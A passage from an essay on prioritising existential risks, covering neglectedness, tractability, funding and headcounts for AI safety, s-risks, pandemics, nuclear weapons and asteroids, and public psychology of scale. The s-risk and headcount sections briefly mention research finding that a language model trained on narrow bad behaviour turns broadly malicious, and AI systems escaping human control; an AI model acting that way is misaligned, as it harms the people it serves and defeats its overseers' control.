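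A field can also be too small to use a donor's money well. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), Šimčikas reports that he found almost no one working on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. He first saw this as an advantage, but later realised that anyone starting such work would have no experts to learn from and would have to hire beginners and interest people in a problem they had never heard of. Another commenter on Kwa's post considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation to give to.

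Šimčikas considers this only a minor argument against new causes. The first people to work on a problem learn whether it is promising, which helps anyone who might follow. A large funder can also pay the set-up costs and reach the better opportunities beyond them, while a donor with $10,000 may not be able to. Such a donor should ask what a gift of that size would do, rather than use a smooth curve to estimate the effect of one extra dollar.

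Any contribution to a field with no resources is an infinite percentage increase, so the formula breaks down. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### Why other people aren't working on it

Low spending may mean that other funders looked at a problem and decided against it. If they were well informed and shared the donor's values, they would move money towards the best opportunities until the next dollar did equal good in every field they funded. A field with little money would then be no better than one with a lot, and a field with none would probably be worse. Ageing, for example, causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but few institutes study how to prevent its causes. According to 80,000 Hours, one reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

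The usual reply is that other funders have different values. Suppose returns to spending are logarithmic, and a donor values solving a problem at v while other funders value it at w. If equally tractable problems compete for the other funders' money, they will spend on each in proportion to w. For the donor, the value of the next dollar is proportional to v divided by past spending, and therefore to v/w. If she values solving a problem 100 times as much as they do, her money does 100 times as much good there, by her own standards, as on a problem that she and they value equally. If they spend less on a problem only because they know it is harder, she gains nothing by choosing it.

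Longtermists have a good explanation for the neglect of existential risks. People who don't exist yet can't vote, donate or buy anything, and most living people give them much less weight than longtermists do. This explanation doesn't cover projects that other longtermists have declined to fund. If a foundation with the same values has studied a proposal and turned it down, the proposal's lack of funding is a reason for caution.

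Other people may also make mistakes about which problems to work on. *Against neglectedness* notes that of 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia, only four appeared to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem in that area. If people do overlook important problems, neglected ones may well be promising. But such mistakes also weaken the case against popular causes, because people who don't choose the best projects first will leave some of them undone in crowded fields too.

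The post *Neglectedness is overrated* makes the related objection that great social changes have come from mass movements and broad alliances, not from picking problems nobody else was working on. A commenter replies that effort in a popular cause isn't wasted, but that people have limited time and money and should compare what their effort achieves there with what it would achieve elsewhere. The success of a large movement doesn't show how much one more supporter contributed to it.

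### How much tractability varies

Two equally important problems with the same funding can differ in tractability, or how easily people can solve them. Kwa argues that under logarithmic returns this difference is usually less than 100-fold. He assumes that doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or roughly 1,000 times the resources, for about the same chance, and he thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times easier, and such opportunities are rare. Spending on different problems can vary by a factor of a million, so if he is right, neglectedness will often matter more than tractability.

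Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible to solve, such as teleportation, and for problems nobody knows how to start solving. He also excludes problems with linear returns, such as a heap of rubbish where each load costs the same to remove.

*ITN 201* (Vaintrob, 2025) shows how Kwa's rule can mislead people who define a problem too broadly. Suppose the problem is to vaccinate 100 people, and someone adds 100,000 others in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important and just as neglected. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the broader problem seems ten times better to work on, although the money would go to the same 100 people. Tractability actually falls about 1,000-fold, because nobody can reach the added people.

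Vaintrob warns that people make similar errors by accident when goals are vague and ambitious. One of her examples is research on making AI systems behave as intended. She thinks no amount of funding for this research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. Someone comparing it with other work should count only the part of the risk that it could remove.

Donors can also easily overestimate neglectedness by counting the benefits of solving a broad problem but only the spending on a narrow part of it. For instance, few people describe their job as improving how institutions make decisions, but many others do work that has this effect. A donor who counts only the first group will think the field is much more neglected than it is.

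A risk can also be hard to change because the outcome is already almost settled, even if nobody knows which way. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two campaigns for a city bill, each with an even chance of success. In one, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has probably taken a strong public position that most of them will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know whether it is for or against the bill. Lobbying the council is much less useful in the second case, even though the bill is equally likely to pass. Forethought considers this a real but modest reason to expect less from work to make the future flourish. The same reasoning applies to extinction, since even a 50% risk might be almost impossible to change.

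*Against neglectedness* argues that how well a person suits a problem can matter more than diminishing returns, because a few unusual people make most of the progress. In a comment on the essay, a member of 80,000 Hours points out that the framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a 100-fold difference. Personal fit matters much more to someone choosing a career than to a donor, who contributes money rather than skills.

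Scoring problems on several uncertain factors can produce huge differences between them. 80,000 Hours's scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but the organization doesn't believe the true differences are that large. The scores may contain mistakes, and work on less urgent problems may prove useful in unexpected ways.

### How much spending would end the priority

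Greaves and MacAskill say the case for reducing existential risk depends on neglectedness. If so, the case should no longer hold once enough is spent on reducing the risk, though they are unsure whether a tenth of the world's output would be enough. Greaves and Tarsney use logarithmic returns to estimate how much spending would be best.

They assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, or 0.001% of its output. They then compare the value of spending another dollar this way with that of giving it to someone in extreme poverty, who lives on about $500 a year. If spending the dollar on existential risk is ten times as valuable, the two become equal when that spending rises tenfold, to $10 billion a year. If it is 10,000 times as valuable, spending would have to reach $10 trillion a year, a tenth of the world's output.

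Greaves and Tarsney put the best level of spending higher than this because they assume that the best policy would also share the remaining income equally. Everyone would then have up to about $12,500 a year, 25 times what the poorest have now, so an extra dollar would be worth much less to them than it is to the poorest today. The table adds values between their two cases.

| Value of a dollar spent on existential risk now, compared with a dollar for the poorest | Yearly spending at which they become equal, if the poorest stay as poor | Best share of world output if everyone else's income is equal |
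|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $10 billion | 0.25% |
| 100 times | $100 billion | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | $1 trillion | 20% |
| 10,000 times | $10 trillion | 71% |

Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe the advantage is ten to one or less, while others believe it is 10,000 to one or more. They think a wide range of views is reasonable because estimates of the number of future lives differ widely. Strong longtermism requires the far-future benefits to be many times larger, so it would stop being true before the two kinds of spending became equally beneficial.

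Greaves and MacAskill's own figures give AI safety an even larger advantage. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety spending saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. If that spending started at $1 billion a year and its returns followed the logarithmic rule, it would have to reach $4 trillion a year before bednets were equally good. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, the advantage is 40 trillion to one, and the world could not afford to spend enough to remove it.

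Neglectedness is therefore crucial if the future is fairly small, but much less so if it is as large as Greaves and MacAskill believe. In that case, a risk would lose its priority only when extra work had almost no effect on it. This could happen in particular fields, and will in asteroid detection once astronomers have found every large asteroid. The logarithmic rule can't describe that point, because it implies that more money always helps. Greaves and Tarsney consider the evidence for the rule far from conclusive, and Cotton-Barratt intends it for the middle of a field's development, not for spending on the scale of the whole economy.

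Longtermism could require anything from a small change in budgets to a transformation of society. Minimal longtermism, as Greaves and Tarsney define it, is the view that donors, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. It could be true even if this work stopped being a priority once it received 2% of the world's output. Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many other ways to greatly improve the far future, and that the far future is the main consideration in nearly all decisions. On this view, both claims would probably remain true for decades even if more than half of the world's output went to the best long-term work.

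They think the standard argument supports only the minimal view, because it compares a few uses of money at today's levels of spending. Outside existential risk, they think the most promising options are investing money for later donors and preparing to settle space. They are much less sure about trying to permanently improve moral values or political institutions, partly because enormous numbers of people have tried to do so for thousands of years.

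They describe two ways a society might spend a large share of its output on the far future. In one, most people work directly on preventing catastrophes, and little money is left for health care, leisure or the arts. In the other, the best opportunities for direct work soon run out, and the most useful things left to pay for are good government, education and prosperity, which also benefit people now. They think the first is somewhat less plausible, because people would probably burn out or rebel.

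The size of the advantage also affects whether longtermism applies to everyday decisions. Greaves and Tarsney consider an argument that even your choice of breakfast matters to the far future. A cheaper breakfast leaves more money to save, a healthier one makes people more productive, and both slightly affect economic growth. If the best long-term work is only 10 or 100 times better than helping the poor, these faint effects may matter less than whether you enjoy your breakfast. If it is ten billion times better, the effects might matter more, but you would also need to know whether faster growth makes the far future better or worse.

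## How many people and how much money go to these risks

Greaves and Tarsney start their estimate of the best level of spending from about $1 billion a year on all existential risks. Grants for AI safety alone will probably total almost twice that in 2026. Other risks still get very little, and the number of people working on some of them depends on whether we count those who reduce the risk for reasons unrelated to the far future.

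### AI safety

Around 2020, one major foundation in the field spent less than $30 million a year on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, now the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other main funders. The table groups the seven smallest together and adds up the columns.

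| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
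| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. But the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend.

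The number of people has grown more slowly. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked in policy, advocacy and similar areas. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess.

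These guesses could easily be too low. The count gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety researchers, but one commenter thought the team had more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising as more organisations are identified, and suggested that the present figure might be too low by 50% to 100%. The count also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time.

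Narrower definitions give smaller numbers. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals and containing those that don't. None of these estimates exceeds a few thousand, even after a generous correction for people missed.

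Money may no longer be the field's main shortage. Coefficient says that its work is limited mainly by its own staff's time, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory where McAleese had counted about ten people.

AI safety donors now give more than GiveWell directs to the global health programmes it considers most cost-effective, such as bednets. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and projects that the total for 2026 will approach or exceed $1 billion. Global health as a whole still gets far more than AI safety, since governments and other donors spend tens of billions of dollars a year on health in poorer countries.

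The gap could narrow further. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion between them for philanthropy, according to The Next Web. Giving away a tenth of it each year would come to $37 billion. Most of this wealth depends on the value of two AI companies, and nobody knows how much of it will go to safety.

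So far, however, the growth has come mainly from people who were already convinced. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. Coefficient says it is giving more because powerful AI may arrive within a few years, it wants organisations to be ready for new donors, and it is finding more projects worth funding. It does not mention changing its view of how many people might live in the future.

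### Suffering risks

In 2016, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that it was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks, but there are now at least two. The charity's entry in the official register for England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, lists 17 employees and spending of £2.36 million in 2024. Its income fell from £3.38 million in 2022 to £2.31 million in 2024. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the center reports that its executive director and then its research director left during the year, and asks for $400,000 to hire more staff.

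The second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, is much smaller. It said in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that $200,000 would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. According to an earlier appeal, its yearly budget had been around $125,000. The two organisations together spend roughly $3 million a year, about one six-hundredth of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

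80,000 Hours' 2022 profile *S-risks* estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

The s-risk total depends on counting only money that goes explicitly to s-risks. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) describes a funder that gave around $30 million in 2025 and concentrates on conflict involving AI systems, misuse of AI by cruel or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. These are close to the main ways s-risks could arise, so counting even half of that money would make the total several times larger. The fund also supports work on animal welfare and democracy, so not all of its money should count towards the total.

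People with other motives can also take up research on these risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped show that a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to act maliciously in general. The group studies this because a malicious AI might cause suffering on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have since followed up on the research, and companies have a commercial reason not to sell a malicious product.

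In its guide to s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the problem may be less neglected than it appears if the best ways to reduce it overlap with other goals. For example, many people try to reduce political polarisation because they want better government, and this might also make s-risks less likely. But the Center thinks people with other goals will leave some useful work undone, such as research on designing AI systems that don't carry out threats against one another. The small number of people working on s-risks is a fairer measure of how neglected that work is.

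### Pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids

Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change still receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics, and that many risks other than AI each have tens of people working on them.

The people and money devoted to pandemic risk are hard to count fully because much of the work has several uses. A hospital network or a vaccine factory built for influenza would also help against an engineered virus, and governments spend billions of dollars on them. Few of the people who do this work are trying to prevent extinction. Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than the average McDonald's restaurant.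 In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to add one more employee.

Private money for nuclear risk is also scarce. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest donors in the field, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Grants listed by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, ranged from $200,000 to $3 million in 2023 and early 2024. But the American government alone spends more than $2 billion a year to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Whether that spending should count for or against the total spent on reducing nuclear risk depends on whether deterrence makes nuclear war less likely.

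Asteroids get far more attention than the remaining danger would suggest. NASA has recently budgeted over $250 million a year for planetary defence, much of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids that ground-based telescopes have missed. That is about 80 times what the two s-risk organisations spend, although astronomers have already found nearly all the asteroids large enough to threaten humanity. The spending makes more sense as protection for people alive now, since a much smaller asteroid could destroy a city.

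### Research on the long-term future

The two best-known academic centres for research on the far future, both at Oxford, have closed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024. McAleese lists it as having about ten people working on AI safety. The Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025. Greaves was its first director, and Mogensen, Tarsney, Thorstad, Thornley and Wilkinson worked there.

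These closures reduced the number of university posts, but they are poor evidence that donors had lost interest. The Future of Humanity Institute had wealthy supporters and blamed its closure on disputes with the faculty. Much of the work has moved to organisations outside universities, such as Forethought, which studies how society should manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asks for $3.9 million for research on topics such as coups carried out with AI, the rights of digital minds and the governance of space.

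Some organisations with similar names do quite different work. The Centre for Future Generations' *CFG Annual Report 2025* lists the equivalent of 35 full-time staff at the Brussels think tank, but much of their work is about European policy on new technology, so it would be misleading to count them as researchers on the very long-term future.

### Ordinary reasons to reduce the same risks

Concern for future people also appears in law and diplomacy. In 2015 Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. An independent commissioner advises those bodies and can review what they do, but cannot overrule them. In September 2024 United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. It commits governments to take into account "all those generations that do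 not yet exist", but it is not legally binding.

Neither document goes as far as the longtermist argument. The Welsh law is mainly about housing, transport, health and the environment over the next few decades. A Welsh council can obey it without spending anything on preventing extinction, and it does not give future people's interests more weight than those of people alive today on the grounds that there will be more of them.

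The White House accord of September 2026 deals more directly with a risk that concerns longtermists. The White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The agreement should increase the number of people working on AI safety, but we can't tell from it by how many, or whether they will work on catastrophic risks or everyday faults. The companies also have ordinary reasons to sign, including concerns about customers, lawsuits and stricter laws.

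Ordinary motives already account for a good part of the AI safety headcount. At least 135 of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count work for the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, whose job is to protect citizens alive today. Others work for groups such as the AI Now Institute, which focuses mostly on AI's present effects on workers and the public.

The motives of people already working on these risks matter to a donor who wants to know what her next dollar would achieve only because they help predict what will be left undone. An engineer who stops an AI system from escaping human control makes extinction less likely even if she was thinking only of her employer. But someone who wants to protect the present generation will pay for vaccines and safer software, and will have less interest in the refuges that Shulman and Thornley describe, and less still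 in how AI systems might treat digital minds in a thousand years. So although people now work on AI safety and pandemics, few work on what only an impartial concern for the far future would justify.

### Votes, markets and other countries

Part of the explanation is that people who don't exist yet can't vote or buy anything, so they can't reward today's politicians for making their lives safer. Markets can't do much either, because nobody can sell insurance against human extinction.

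Voters don't always reward protection, even when it would benefit them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with government spending on disasters in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. People notice relief more easily than a flood that does no harm, and a catastrophe that never happens is even harder to notice.

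Protection is also a global public good, meaning that everybody benefits whether or not they pay. Suppose a programme to detect new pathogens costs $10 billion and brings benefits of $100 billion, spread evenly over the world's population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it gains $4 billion and has no selfish reason to pay alone. China or India would gain about $17 billion and might pay, though each would rather the other did. Bostrom adds that most of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to later generations, who can't contribute.

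These incentives would produce some neglect even if everyone cared about the future as much as longtermists do. But they can't fully explain the neglect in rich countries. Shulman and Thornley calculate that their set of measures would benefit Americans now alive enough to justify its full cost, even if the rest of the world paid nothing. If their estimates are right, the American government is neglecting its own citizens, which looks more like a mistake than a deliberate choice to put the present first. Someone who thinks Shulman and Thornley exaggerate the risk can deny that the government has made a mistake.

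### How people respond to scale

Many people respond only weakly to the size of a problem, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups in the early 1990s how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how that image makes them feel.

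The study has a serious weakness because its questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the whole population. Respondents who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to see a large difference. Later surveys of environmental goods often found that people would pay more for a larger amount, though rarely in proportion.

Experiments on charity have found the same weak response. In *Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking*, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) tried to correct it by asking people how much they would give to help one person, and then a group. In one version they raised the number of people step by step. Across four studies with 2,045 participants, the questions produced a one-off increase in donations, but people still didn't give more when the group was larger. These studies test the same tendency as the bird study,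 with human beneficiaries and without the confusing percentages, but they don't replicate it.

People may also care more about the share of a problem they solve than about the number of people they help. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. For a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. For one that killed 290,000, it was 100,000. By this standard, saving 9,000 people from the rarer disease would justify the grant, but saving 50,000 from the more common one would not. A donor who thinks this way will find little appeal in lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion.

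These answers are hard to defend as considered values. People have other uses for their money, so they might reasonably refuse to pay 100 times as much to save 100 times as many birds, but that doesn't explain why they would pay almost nothing extra. It also doesn't explain the answers about the medical institute, where the money is fixed and the only question is how many lives it should save. However, different people were asked about each number of birds, so nobody knowingly said that 198,000 more birds were worth only $8. Weak responses like these are evidence that people don't take size into account without help, but not that they would refuse to do so after thinking about it.

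### What people think is lost in extinction

People might understand the numbers involved in extinction and still not mind the loss of future generations. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with studies of more than 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted Parfit's comparison between peace and two wars. Participants considered a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everyone. Nearly all agreed that extinction was the worst outcome. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. Different groups saw different versions of the question.

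| Version | Share who saw the greater difference between 80% and 100% |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| It kills zebras instead of people | 44% |
| It makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% |
| Participants are told that survivors would recover and humanity would last a long time | 50% |
| Participants are told that this long future would also be much better than the present | 77% |

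The 23% in the first row confirms Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him. Their answer is not obviously wrong. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone with a person-affecting view should consider the first greater.

The other versions suggest that few participants firmly hold such a view. On a strict person-affecting view, it should make almost no difference whether the people who would otherwise never exist have wonderful lives. Yet the share of participants who thought extinction uniquely bad more than tripled when they were told that these people would have wonderful lives. The infertility version points to a simpler explanation for some of the original answers, which is that people focused on the violent deaths and gave little thought to what came afterwards. Part of the public's lack of concern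 therefore seems to come from not thinking about the long-term consequences.

But a difference in values remains. Half of the participants in the fourth version knew that humanity would otherwise survive for a long time and still thought the first difference was greater. They may have doubted that the future would be good, or they may care more about people who exist. The 77% also supports longtermism less than it seems to, because the researchers told participants to assume a splendid future, while a donor has to estimate how likely one is. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants would give up much for a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction, and someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad might not.

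Suffering risks have a further disadvantage in attracting support. Althaus and Gloor point out that people have selfish reasons to prevent extinction, since it would kill them and their families. The victims of an s-risk may live far in the future and have strange or very simple minds, for which people feel little sympathy. This would help explain why s-risks have gained so little from the recent growth in AI safety funding. But this lack of sympathy isn't evidence about how likely s-risks are, and a donor who expects them to be very improbable could have a considered reason to spend her money elsewhere.
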